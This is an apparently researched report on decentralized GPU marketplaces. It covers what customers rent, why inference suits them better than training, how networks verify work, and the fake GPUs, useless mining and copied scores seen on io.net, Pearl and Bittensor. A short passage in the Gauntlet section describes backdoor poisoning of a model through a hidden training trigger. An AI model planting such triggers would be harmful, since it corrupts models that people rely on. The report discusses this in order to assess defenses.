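By each network's latest figure, customers of Akash, Render and io.net together pay for the equivalent of about 850 H100s, roughly half the number needed for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Aethir would add almost ten times as much if its claim is right, so any estimate of the whole market depends largely on one company's unconfirmed figure.

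The conversion estimates how many H100s the revenue could rent, not how many GPUs were in use. Akash's customers leased an average of 84 GPUs in the first quarter. They paid no more than $1.40 an hour for each, because many were cheaper than an H100. H100s can also rent for less on a marketplace. DEXTools quotes $1.20 to $1.80 an hour for one on Akash, and at $1.50 the first-quarter revenue would pay for 78. Even with these adjustments, the total is dozens of GPUs rather than thousands.

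### What customers run

Much of the computing Akash rents out is not used for AI. It had 583 active leases and 84 GPUs on lease, so at most one lease in seven included a GPU. The rest used only ordinary processors, for jobs such as websites, game servers and the computers that keep other blockchains running. GPU jobs probably account for more of the money, since GPUs cost more to rent.

No comparable count breaks down GPU jobs by purpose. Most of Render's recorded output is images, with more than 68 million frames finished so far, although the network opened a second platform for AI and other computing in 2025. On other networks, the usual AI job is inference, or running a finished model to answer a customer's request. According to TokenPost's account of Messari's report, Akash's customers use a much larger share of its GPUs and processors than of its storage mainly because they run inference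 and related tasks. They used 3.6 percent of the storage on offer, which would be surprising if many were training models on large datasets.

Livepeer, a network for processing video, has a clearer breakdown. Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* reports Messari's finding that AI inference was the largest source of the network's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Customers paid a total of $257,300 that quarter, slightly more than Akash's lease revenue.

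Training happens on a smaller scale. Javed describes two students who used Akash at a 24-hour programming contest to train several versions of a model that recognizes hand gestures. Customers can also rent a GPU for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular task with a modest amount of new data. Some scientific work also suits these networks, especially work made up of many separate simulations, like the protein studies that volunteers ran for Folding@home.

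### Why these jobs fit

Each of these jobs fits on one machine or can be split into pieces that do. The first limit is the GPU's memory. In 16-bit format each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Training the same model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, because the machine must also store the current changes to the weights and a record of earlier ones. Common fine-tuning methods avoid most of this extra memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of new ones.

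Providers and startups have designed their services around this limit. Akash Homenode is meant for inference and began with three kinds of GPU, the RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the RTX 6000 Ada. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two newer companies, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, building similar services for smaller open models. Far Labs plans to split a model across several home computers when it is too big for one, and claims it can keep the delay to a tenth of a second or less.

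Slow connections between machines matter little when each machine can work independently. An inference request and its answer are usually a few pages of text. In a rendering job, each machine receives the scene once and returns finished frames. But when machines train a model together, the simplest method requires them to exchange updates as large as the model. An update for a model with 8 billion weights is 16 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes to send over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. A training run may need many thousands of updates, so training over the internet depends on techniques that make exchanges smaller or less frequent.

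Failures also do less damage when jobs are short. If a provider disappears during an inference request, the customer's software can send the request to another machine. If it disappears while rendering a frame, only that frame has to be rendered again. A training job loses all progress since its last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the other machines working on it may have to wait while the customer finds a replacement. MEXC's *AKT After the AI Rally* (2026) therefore recommends Akash mainly for inference and for batches of independent jobs, and advises anyone planning a long training run to save checkpoints and expect providers to leave.

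### How fast demand is growing

Defenders reply that today's revenue understates the networks' prospects. In *DePIN's Revenue Pivot*, Noda (2026) argues that the first quarter of 2026 showed who pays for these networks, with business customers who need inference, storage and other computing replacing token subsidies as the main source of growth.

Inference on Akash gives the argument some support. In the first quarter, AkashML, a service that runs open AI models on Akash's GPUs, was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, which directs requests to many model providers. Tokens here are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to Index.vn, the number reached 6.58 billion in one day that spring. Javed says AkashML had already passed the large internet company Cloudflare in daily volume on OpenRouter. Developers there can easily switch providers, so they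 had little reason to stay if the service was poor.

But billions of tokens do not require many GPUs. Producing one token takes about two FLOP for each of the model's weights. If all 6.58 billion tokens had come from a model with 70 billion weights, one of the sizes AkashML offers, producing them would have taken about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Thirteen H100s could do that in a day at 40 percent of top speed. Inference often runs far less efficiently, but even at 5 percent of top speed, about 107 H100s would be enough.

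The tokens were also cheap. Javed quotes AkashML prices of $2 to $4 per million. Even at $2, 1.7 billion tokens a day would bring in $3,400, more than the $2,800 a day Akash earned from all its leases in the first quarter. Either customers paid much less than the quoted price, or AkashML reached that volume only late in the quarter, or some of its income did not appear as lease revenue.

Livepeer's growth is easier to connect to revenue. It processed 72 percent more video in the first quarter than in the quarter before, and its fees rose 34 percent to a record, so customers were paying less per minute of video.

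Other networks have not grown so steadily. Customers spent $1.66 million on Render from June to November 2026, 4 percent more than in the same months of 2025. Excluding the best month in each year, spending fell 26 percent. Salad's projected $4.3 million a year equals $2.5 million over seven months, but Render's total sales from May through November, including any from Salad, were $1.75 million. Nosana, another GPU marketplace, ran 229,000 jobs in October 2025 and 146,000 in April 2026.

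Defenders also point to the shortage of computing elsewhere. *Fink Flags Compute Shortage That Decentralized Networks Are Racing to Fill* quotes Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, who said in July that demand was growing faster and that the country was not investing fast enough. The article also cites IBM research that found ordinary servers used only 12 to 18 percent of their capacity on average. A marketplace that could sell the unused capacity would seem to have both customers and supply.

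The shortage can also hurt a marketplace. The price of an H100 rose almost 40 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, and over the same months more than half of Akash's GPUs left the network. MEXC suggests that owners may have found better offers elsewhere. When good GPUs are scarce, their owners can rent them to a large customer for a year instead of waiting for short jobs on Akash. The machines left idle are more likely to be gaming cards and old servers, which can run small models but are less useful for training large ones.

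The defenders have a better case on subsidies. The Solana networks that Syndica follows paid hardware owners about $13 million in January 2025. In April 2026 they paid out $1.8 million and earned $2.8 million. Helium Mobile, a phone service, brought in $2.3 million of those earnings, and Render, a computing network, brought in $221,000. The fact that earnings exceeded payouts is therefore mostly evidence of demand for phone service.

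## How a network checks that the work was done

Customers and token holders pay strangers for work they cannot watch. A provider can list a GPU it does not own, run a less demanding job than the one it sold, or do the job faithfully and produce nothing of value. Each problem needs its own check. A speed test can show that a fast GPU exists, but not what it did after the test. Repeating a calculation can show that the provider ran the right program, without showing whether the program was useful. Testing whether a model has improved can show that the work was worth paying for, but not how much computing went into it.

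Volunteer projects such as Folding@home paid nothing, so nobody had a financial motive to cheat. Bitcoin pays strangers for computing, but its puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check. Lin and Zhang (2026), who propose a peer-to-peer inference market in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, point out that checking an AI model's answer, by contrast, takes about as much computation as producing it.

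### Testing the hardware

In a benchmark challenge, the network sends a provider a calculation with a known answer and times the reply. A calculation that needs 60 gigabytes of memory will run very slowly on a gaming card that has 24. If every listed GPU must answer at the same moment, a provider cannot easily pass off one GPU as ten. A one-minute challenge each day takes up only 0.07 percent of the machine's time.

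Lin and Zhang would use known-answer tests to admit new providers, but only as evidence of what a machine can do. A provider could pass the test on a rented GPU and then do the paid work on a slower one. Surprise tests make this harder but don't rule it out.

*Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025), written by staff of the compute marketplace Lilypad, suggests watching the GPU during the job. A background program records memory use and load up to ten times a second, and the network compares the pattern with that of a known job. But the program runs on the provider's own computer, so a skilled provider could probably fake the readings.

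### Repeating the job on another machine

A provider with a real GPU can still cut corners and return plausible text. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking inference, lists some ways to do this: rounding the model's numbers more coarsely, pruning its weights, compressing its working memory or quietly changing the customer's prompt.

The obvious check is to have someone else run the same job. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2020) describes two early Golem protocols of this kind. One spot-checked pieces of a job, which suits rendering. A later one ran every computation twice and brought in another provider if the two results differed. Another marketplace, iExec, repeated a job until enough providers agreed on the result.

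Running every job twice doubles the cost, and it misses the error if both providers return the same wrong answer. Researchers have proposed rewarding the first conspirator to betray the other. Eisele and colleagues note that this proposal does not deal with conspirators who already trust each other. An extreme case of such trust is one person owning both machines.

Two GPUs can also produce different results when both have done the work correctly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and how it groups them varies with the chip, the driver and the software library. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally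 likely words comes next, and everything after that word may then change.

Boniardi and colleagues conclude that repeating a computation and looking for an identical result cannot verify work done on GPUs, but later evidence is more encouraging. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to BeeNet, a small inference network, with the models set to always choose the likeliest word. The answers from each model matched word for word, although all the machines reported the same type of GPU, the RTX 4090. *Verde* (2025), a paper from the startup Gensyn, addresses the harder case of mixed hardware with RepOps, a software library that makes different machines produce identical results. Exact comparison therefore seems practical if a network restricts the hardware or the software, but that makes the network less open to whatever machines people own.

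### Random audits and what a cheat can lose

A network can save money by repeating only a random sample of jobs and punishing the cheats it finds. MODICUM, the system that Eisele and colleagues designed, works like this:

1. The customer and the provider each put down a deposit and name mediators they trust.
2. The customer repeats a random sample of the jobs and compares the results.
3. If the results differ, a mediator both sides trust runs the job again and decides who is at fault.
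4. A program on the blockchain fines that side.

Only the customer has to accept the result, so the rest of the network does not need to repeat the job. The deposits also guard against dishonest customers, who might submit a program that behaves differently on each machine and then refuse to pay. But MODICUM handles only jobs that are not urgent and give the same result every time they are run, and Ethereum's transaction fees at the time made it economical only for very long jobs.

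How many jobs must the customer check? Suppose a provider earns *r* for a job and can save *c* by faking it. The audits catch a fake with probability *p*, and the provider then loses both the payment and a stake *S*. On average, compared with honest work:

gain from cheating = c − p × (r + S)

Honesty pays when this is negative:

p > c ÷ (r + S)

If a job pays $2 and costs $1.50 to do properly, a worker can save the full $1.50 by faking it. Without a stake, the network must catch more than 75 percent of fakes to make cheating less profitable than honest work, which means repeating at least three jobs in four. If the worker forfeits a $100 stake when caught, catching 1.5 percent of fakes is enough.

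The rule holds only under several assumptions:

- **Audits recognize a fake.** If they miss half the fakes they examine, the network has to audit twice as many jobs.
- **The stake keeps its value.** In the example, a network that catches 2 percent of fakes needs a stake worth at least $73, so a 27 percent fall in the token's price would make cheating profitable.
- **A banned provider cannot simply return.** If new identities are free, a cheat loses only what it has already deposited or earned, and the threat of a ban or a bad reputation means little.
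- **The verdict comes quickly.** A provider that fakes 100 jobs before the first verdict saves $150. With a 1.5 percent chance of detection per job, it has a 78 percent chance of losing its $100 stake and forfeits about $3 in payments on average. The expected loss is $81, so cheating pays.
- **The cheat wants money.** A fine may not deter someone who wants to ruin a model or plant a hidden flaw in it.

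Lin and Zhang's design deals with some of these problems by using unpaid earnings as the stake. The network holds each payment for a week, and a provider caught cheating loses everything it is owed. A busy provider therefore has more to lose, and a new one can join without much capital. The network chooses which jobs to audit by combining each signed receipt with a random number published only after the receipt is on record. This prevents both the provider and the operator from predicting or influencing the choice.

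A provider that does 2,000 jobs a day has about 14,000 payments outstanding. If cheating saves the full price of a job and audits detect 90 percent of fakes, the network needs to audit one job in 12,600. Lin and Zhang double that rate for safety, giving 0.32 audits per provider per day, or about one every three days. The number of daily audits stays the same if the provider takes on more work, because its unpaid earnings grow at the same rate.

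New identities start with nothing to lose, so the network always audits their first job and then checks less often as their earnings build up. At 2,000 jobs a day, a newcomer goes through about 21 audits before it reaches the normal rate. A cheat who returns under a new name has to go through the early audits again.

False accusations set a stricter limit. More audits catch more cheats, but they also wrongly accuse more honest providers, who then lose a week's pay. If honest providers will accept losing 1 percent of their income this way, audits must wrongly accuse them no more than 0.9 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 percent, no audit rate works, because any rate high enough to deter cheats costs honest providers more than they will accept. A larger network or a longer holding period doesn't help.

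These results come from a model that assumes providers care only about expected profit, auditors don't collude with them, and a provider is stopped as soon as it is caught. Slow verdicts would therefore weaken the results. BeeNet's operator says it uses random repeats and a seven-day holding period, but Lin and Zhang could not confirm how the system works internally, and they sent too few requests to measure how often it catches cheats or accuses honest providers.

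### Settling a dispute over one step

When two providers disagree about a long computation, a referee can settle the dispute by repeating only one step. TrueBit, an early system that Eisele and colleagues describe, has both sides compare the state of their machines partway through. If the states match, the error came later, and if they differ, it came earlier. Each comparison halves the part in dispute, so a job of a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. A program on the blockchain then runs the one remaining step to determine which provider was wrong.

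Somebody must still repeat the whole job to notice an error. If cheating is uncommon, checkers rarely find anything and may stop looking, so TrueBit occasionally plants errors and rewards the people who find them. Eisele and colleagues consider the procedure inefficient for complex tasks.

*Verde* adapts the method to AI training. Several providers train the same model, and a referee needs only one of them to be honest. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but at least twice as much as training once. The providers must also be independent, because two that rent from the same data center could fail in the same way. The paper leaves for later how to pay providers for taking part in disputes and how to run the referee on a blockchain. Ethereum's built-in computer, for example, cannot directly handle the decimal numbers that AI uses.

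### Trusted hardware

Some chips let a customer check which program they are running. The program runs in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key built in at the factory. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the program they ordered.

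This confirms the hardware and the program together, and the job runs at close to normal speed. But customers must trust the manufacturer and hope nobody has broken the protection. Lui and colleagues see this as a bigger risk on open networks than in ordinary clouds. A cloud company can inspect the low-level software on its machines, while a stranger could install an older version with known flaws. An owner can also lower a chip's voltage to cause errors that nobody notices.

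Nvidia's H100 has this protection, but Boniardi and colleagues note that ordinary gaming GPUs do not. A network that required it would shut out most of the home computers that marketplaces hope to attract. Such a network would also depend on a few chip companies, which governments can regulate.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights so that nobody can swap them later. It then turns the calculation into a long list of equations and answers random questions about them. If the equations do not hold, the provider will almost certainly give a wrong answer. For a sum of a million terms, 20 short rounds of questions are enough.

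Anyone can check such a proof, usually within seconds, without trusting the provider or its chip, but producing one takes a lot of computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measures the resources several systems use. It explains that proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very large whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. To prove a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the software handles about 2.9 terabytes of data in GPU memory, one layer at a time.

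Solberg (2026), of the company MoonMath.ai, reports much lower costs for inference in *Sable*:

| Work proved | Model | Time to make the proof | Cost compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of inference, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 34–48 seconds | 249–341 times |
| One fine-tuning step, measured by Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 38–253 seconds | 5,000–11,100 times |
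| Inference on 4,096 tokens, all layers, measured by Solberg | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | 41–50 times |

Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, while the request itself would sell for 1 or 2 cents at AkashML's quoted prices. Proving every answer is still too expensive for a cheap inference service, but proving 1.5 percent of them would add only 60 to 75 percent to the computing cost.

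Sable achieves this partly by proving less. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which picks the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time. Its proofs are about 135 megabytes and are not zero-knowledge, so many of them together would reveal the model's weights. The system therefore suits openly published models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights. On one H100, it processes about 111 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights, but by default each proof confirms only one token of the output.

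Proving that training was done correctly is much further from practical use. The fine-tuning in the table saves compute by leaving most of the weights unchanged. Even so, proving 1.5 percent of the steps would take at least 75 times as much compute as the training itself. If full training had the same overhead per step, proving every step of a 10²⁵ FLOP run as fast as 1,600 H100s could carry it out would take about 8 million H100s.

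Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that a model reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor, and the computation needed does not depend on how long the training took. Xia and colleagues report that the main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but they added up separately timed parts rather than timing a complete audit. The proof shows only how well the model performs, so it cannot establish how much computing a provider should be paid for.

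Encryption that lets a provider work on data it cannot read costs even more. Boniardi and colleagues put the cost at an estimated $5,000 per token a language model produces, about 500,000 times too much for commercial use.

### Fingerprints of a model's work

Many networks could accept strong statistical evidence instead of proof. With *TOPLOC*, a method for checking inference, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's intermediate results along with the answer. A checker runs the same model over the finished text and compares its results with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This is faster than the original job because the checker doesn't have to generate the answer word by word.

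The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the raw results. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or number format and never flagged an honest provider. If it performs as well in ordinary use, it would easily meet Lin and Zhang's 0.9 percent limit. The checker still needs a copy of the model and a GPU that can run it.

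*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check in which the provider commits to every intermediate result and the checker asks to see a few randomly chosen paths through the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. A provider who changed only a small part of the calculation might escape any given check.

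Boniardi and colleagues suggest two simpler tests. The first is to train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question, which the network later asks. Their example is a request to list the first three US presidents, but the expected answer is the correct names, which almost any language model would give. The question must stay secret and be one that other models would get wrong. The second test compares the meaning of two answers instead of their exact words. This allows for differences between GPUs, but it could also let through a cheaper model that gives similar answers.

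### Gauntlet: paying for useful updates

In a joint training run, a network can also score a contribution by whether it improves the model. Gauntlet, a system on Bittensor, does this. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and tested it on a model with 1.2 billion weights. They later used it to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join.

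An older method, proof of learning, repeats parts of the training to check that the provider followed the prescribed steps. Gauntlet's designers wanted participants, called peers, to be free to improve on those steps, for example by training on more data than required.

The run proceeds in rounds. Each peer trains its own copy of the model for a while and then uploads a pseudo-gradient, the resulting change in the weights. A validator decides which of these updates to use:

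1. **Quick checks.** The validator confirms that the update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the peer's weights with its own to see whether the peer has fallen behind. Each failure cuts part of the peer's score by a quarter, so five in a row remove about three-quarters of it.
2. **Effect on the model.** The validator measures the model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts text, before and after applying a scaled-down version of the update. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the update scores 0.004.
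3. **Assigned and unassigned data.** Each peer must train on particular pieces of text. The validator measures the improvement on that text and on text chosen at random. An honest peer's update should usually help more with its assigned text. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it has no such advantage, and over many rounds this part of the copier's score stays near zero.
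4. **Lasting rankings.** Scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the smaller run the validator had time to test only five peers each round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers it tests against each other and updates a long-term rating, much as chess players gain and lose rating points.

The validator multiplies the rating by the data-comparison score to decide who gets paid and whose updates count. In simulations, a peer that trained on twice the usual data rose above the others, and one three rounds behind soon dropped.

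Gauntlet also limits the size of updates. Without a limit, a peer could ruin the model with one enormous update before its rating had time to fall. In the smaller run, the software rescaled all updates to the same size. For Covenant-72B, it scaled them relative to the median size.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 24.4 peers were active in each round and that the validator used updates from 16.9 of them. The run accepted at most 20 updates a round, so on average at least 4.4 peers would have been left out even if all of them had done good work. The gap of 7.5 therefore doesn't show how many bad updates Gauntlet caught.

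Gauntlet provides evidence that an update helped the model and that the peer probably trained on its assigned text. It does not measure how much computing the peer did or on what hardware. The organizers of Covenant-72B expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs, but Gauntlet tests only the update. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that the smaller run used 100 to 200 billion tokens of training text, because peers decided how much to process. A regulator trying to determine the exact FLOP of such a run would have the same difficulty.

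A useful update can also be harmful. Lui and colleagues trained a small image classifier on data in which 0.5 percent of the pictures contained a hidden trigger. The trigger then worked 98 percent of the time, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed at about 92 percent. They did not test Gauntlet, but an attack like this could easily pass a check that measures only average performance.

The system also concentrates power. In the version described in 2025, the validator with the largest stake chose which peers' updates counted and supplied the official copy of the model. Payment rises with the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score, so someone with ten GPUs earns more by combining them into one strong peer than by running ten weak ones. This discourages fake identities but favors large providers over home users.

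### What the networks use today

The large marketplaces use much simpler checks than the research might suggest. A survey by Lui and colleagues lists each network's security mechanism. For five of the eleven networks it classes purely as suppliers of computing, it lists only the method the blockchain uses to reach agreement, which does not check the computing. It lists zero-knowledge proofs for none of the eleven.

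| Network | Mechanism | Who or what judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| Akash | Blockchain agreement; customers can end a lease | The customer |
| Render | Provider reputation and "proof of render" | Mainly the finished images and the provider's record |
| io.net | Rewards, and loss of stake for bad behavior | The network's own tests |
| Golem | Spot checks or double execution in its early protocols | A comparison of results |
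| Lilypad | Mediators | A third party that settles disputes |
| Gensyn | Proof of learning in the survey, dispute games in *Verde* | A referee, which *Verde* left unfinished for blockchains |
| Bittensor | Validators' scores | The validators of each subnet, by their own rules |

Bittensor has the most varied checks because each subnet sets its own. Gauntlet shows that these checks can be sophisticated, but good tests on one subnet are little evidence of good tests on another. *PoGO* (2025), which proposes a rival system, warns that dishonest participants can collude to manipulate Bittensor's scores. The network's limit on outlying scores protects miners' pay only while validators with about half the stake remain honest.

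Akash customers have to check the work themselves. They can run a benchmark when the lease begins, send test questions with known answers or repeat part of the job with another provider. Because providers have almost no stake to lose, customers would have to check a large share of the work to make cheating unprofitable.

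## Faked hardware, useless work and theft

Some networks have paid for GPUs that did not exist and for calculations that nobody needed. The best-documented cases are io.net, Pearl and Bittensor. In all three, participants found cheaper ways to earn rewards than doing the work the networks' designers wanted.

### io.net's fake GPUs

In March 2024, io.net raised $30 million and began rewarding people who connected GPUs to its network. Participants expected a share of its token, which it had not yet issued. By late April the reported number of machines was above half a million.

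Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, tried to check how many GPUs io.net had. In a post reproduced by Chainspot (2024), he reported finding 7,648 when he tried to rent some and counting 11,107 by hand in io.net's public list. Two other totals in circulation were 69,415 and 564,306.

The next day io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, published an explanation. According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, he said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect ten days earlier and called it a Sybil attack, in which a few people pose as many participants. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some people were selling virtual GPUs to others who wanted the rewards, and that a leak of user IDs made it possible to show nonexistent machines in the public list.

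After running tests, io.net counted 120,000 "verified" machines, then found that people had gamed this number too. It settled on about 12,000 real, active GPUs, about 2 percent of the highest total. This figure is the company's own, but it is close to Shkreli's hand count.

Faking a GPU was profitable because rewards did not depend on customers using it. Defending io.net, its chief strategy officer said the network served "tens of thousands of compute hours per month". If that means hours on one GPU, 12,000 GPUs could have supplied 8.6 million hours a month, so even 90,000 hours would have been about 1 percent utilization. At that rate, a customer was unlikely to rent a fake machine and notice.

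Shadid apologized, and io.net patched its software. According to CryptoRank (2024), its dashboard now shows connected machines separately from those that have passed a test. A second rewards program for providers began on May 1, three days after Shadid's explanation. io.net's later counts show that the gap between registered and working hardware remained wide.

### Pearl's useless arithmetic

Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in spring 2026, strictly checks its miners' calculations, but almost all the calculations it has paid for appear to have been useless.

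Bitcoin's miners solve puzzles that have no purpose beyond securing the currency. Pearl advertises "proof of useful work". Its miners multiply matrices (large grids of numbers), the operation on which AI models spend most of their computing time. Together AI, a large supplier of computing for AI, endorsed the idea and said GPUs doing AI work could earn Pearl's coin "at no additional cost".

A miner chooses two matrices and commits to them. The software adds noise, multiplies them, and uses the result to produce a random-looking number. If the number is low enough, the miner wins new coins. The network checks that the multiplication is correct and that every entry in the original matrices lies between −64 and 64, but it does not check where the matrices came from. They could come from an AI model answering a customer or from a random number generator. The method's designers said openly that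 miners would choose the matrices, and treated usefulness as a matter of economics.

For *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) wrote a program that mined with random matrices. A mining pool, which combines the work of many miners and shares the winnings, accepted 44 of the program's results. Basu also searched the most widely used mining program for the names of common AI software and found none. That program used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory while running, whereas a language model at a comparable scale would need 16 to 40. All 8,012 machines that Basu examined at the pool could have run AI models, though most seemed to be gaming cards and fewer than 4 percent were as fast as an H100.

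Basu estimated from the network's total speed that Pearl had the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards, that they drew about 112 megawatts, and that they did no useful AI work.

The evidence is strong for the main mining program and weaker for the whole network. The pool supplied about 21 percent of Pearl's computing, and the speeds Basu lists imply that the 8,012 machines supplied only about 5 percent. Basu acknowledges that a text search can miss hidden code and that a small AI model might fit in the memory used. But miners had little reason to do useful work. Basu estimates that running an AI model at the same time would have slowed mining by 10 to 30 percent, and Pearl paid nothing extra for it. At the June price of $0.76 a coin, many miners were already close to breaking even.

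At that price, Pearl was still paying miners about $1.6 million a day in new coins, more than six times what Akash earned from leases in the whole first quarter of 2026.

### What Pearl did to GPU rentals

Some miners rented their GPUs. On vast.ai, a GPU rental site, utilization of cheaper GPUs rose from 57 to 94 percent and their average price rose 38 percent. Prices of the H100 and H200, which fewer people used for mining, rose about 15 percent over the same period. Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl. This assumes both groups' prices would otherwise have risen at the same rate, which six months of stable prices make plausible but do not prove.

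The best evidence that Pearl affected prices is the timing. The rental price of an RTX 3090 had stayed near $0.15 an hour for six months, then rose about 90 percent in the two weeks after the main mining program's public release on May 15. Basu calls this strongly suggestive but does not claim that Pearl was the only cause.

The evidence for an earlier effect is less clear. Basu dates Pearl's launch to about March and credits it with a gradual rise in the RTX 3090's utilization, from 57 to 77 percent, before the May release. But Philpot (2026) dates the launch to April 27, so part of that rise may have preceded it.

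Pearl also drew some hardware away from AI. Basu cites a video in which a miner describes moving five RTX 5090s from an AI inference service to Pearl and earning $220 a day. The miner believed the cards were still doing useful work for AI.

Pearl does not appear to have published a reply to the study, but Basu responds to some likely objections. One is that Pearl plans to let customers submit work in the future, to which Basu answers that the electricity use and the advertising are happening now. Another is that Together AI already sells discounted inference linked to Pearl. Basu says this inference runs on Together's own GPUs, separately from the mining network, and that income from the coin merely subsidizes the price. This second answer is less convincing because, if Together's GPUs earn coins while serving customers, as Together's endorsement suggests, then some of Pearl's mining is useful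 and Basu's figure of zero is slightly too low.

Fixing the reward would be difficult. A statistical test could distinguish the random matrices miners use today from those of a real model, but miners could adapt with almost no effort. Basu suggests making miners use matrices supplied by paying customers, which is more promising but would require Pearl to find enough customers to keep its miners busy.

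### Bittensor's copied scores

Bittensor validators earn more when their scores agree with those of other validators. Testing miners costs money and the scores were public, so some validators copied others' scores instead of running the tests.

Copying could pay better than honest work. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes score a miner at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. A copier who waits and submits the middle score, 0.40, matches the consensus exactly, while two of the three honest validators do not. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, acknowledged in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) that copiers were receiving at least as much credit as honest validators. In the worst case, a few validators would do all the testing while the rest repeated their scores, and a mistake by those few would spread through the subnet.

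Opentensor's remedy was to hide validators' new scores for a while. Validators who copy can then see only old scores, which become less accurate as miners improve or fall behind.

Opentensor tested the idea by simulating a copier with 5 percent of the stake, using real data from 30 subnets. On 10 of them, the copier earned more per token than a typical honest validator even with scores hidden for about a day. On the other 20 it earned less, but at least as much as it would have by depositing its tokens with an honest validator and paying the usual 18 percent fee. Hiding scores for longer also makes new miners wait longer for recognition, and they may lose their places before they get it.

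A later version of the remedy launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. TrustedStake, a company that helps people stake their tokens, has since said that copiers' advantage is negligible, but it markets itself on avoiding copiers (TAO Daily, *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*). Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, says that if miners' rankings on a subnet barely change while the scores are hidden, old scores remain accurate and "nothing can prevent weight copying".

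### Who holds the stake and earns the rewards

Bittensor's limit on outlying scores fails if a small group holds most of a subnet's stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how small that group could be. They analyzed 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets active at the time.

On the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received about 24 percent of the rewards. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake.

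Lui and Sun also found that pay followed stake more closely than performance:

| Correlation with rewards | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance score | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |

A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. The validators' result is unsurprising, because Bittensor deliberately pays more to validators with more stake. The miners' result is more troubling, because miners are supposed to earn money for good work. But successful miners may keep the tokens they earn, in which case high pay would lead to more stake, rather than the reverse. The performance score is also a weak measure of quality, because it reflects agreement among the validators.

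Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, a competitor of Bittensor. Their data stop just before a major change in how Bittensor values subnets, so the figures may not describe the network today. They found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which suggests some of the problem fades with time. But *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, twice as many as Lui and Sun studied, so at least half of them are fairly new.

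Lui and Sun propose capping how much of each wallet's stake counts. Their tests on past data suggest that an attacker would then need more wallets, but one person can own several, so the attacker might not need more people.

### A network gets what its reward measures

io.net rewarded connections, Pearl rewards multiplication and Bittensor rewards validators for agreeing, and participants have supplied plenty of all three. More checking would not always have helped. Pearl's check works as designed, and it confirms correct arithmetic whether or not anyone needs the answer.

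AI work is especially hard to reward well. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) compares several kinds of network and concludes that enforcement is hardest to design for networks that check samples of computing work. The more closely output faked with little computation resembles honest output, the less a sample reveals. Enforcement is also harder when providers can easily put their hardware to another use, probably because a provider who can leave has less to lose from a ban.

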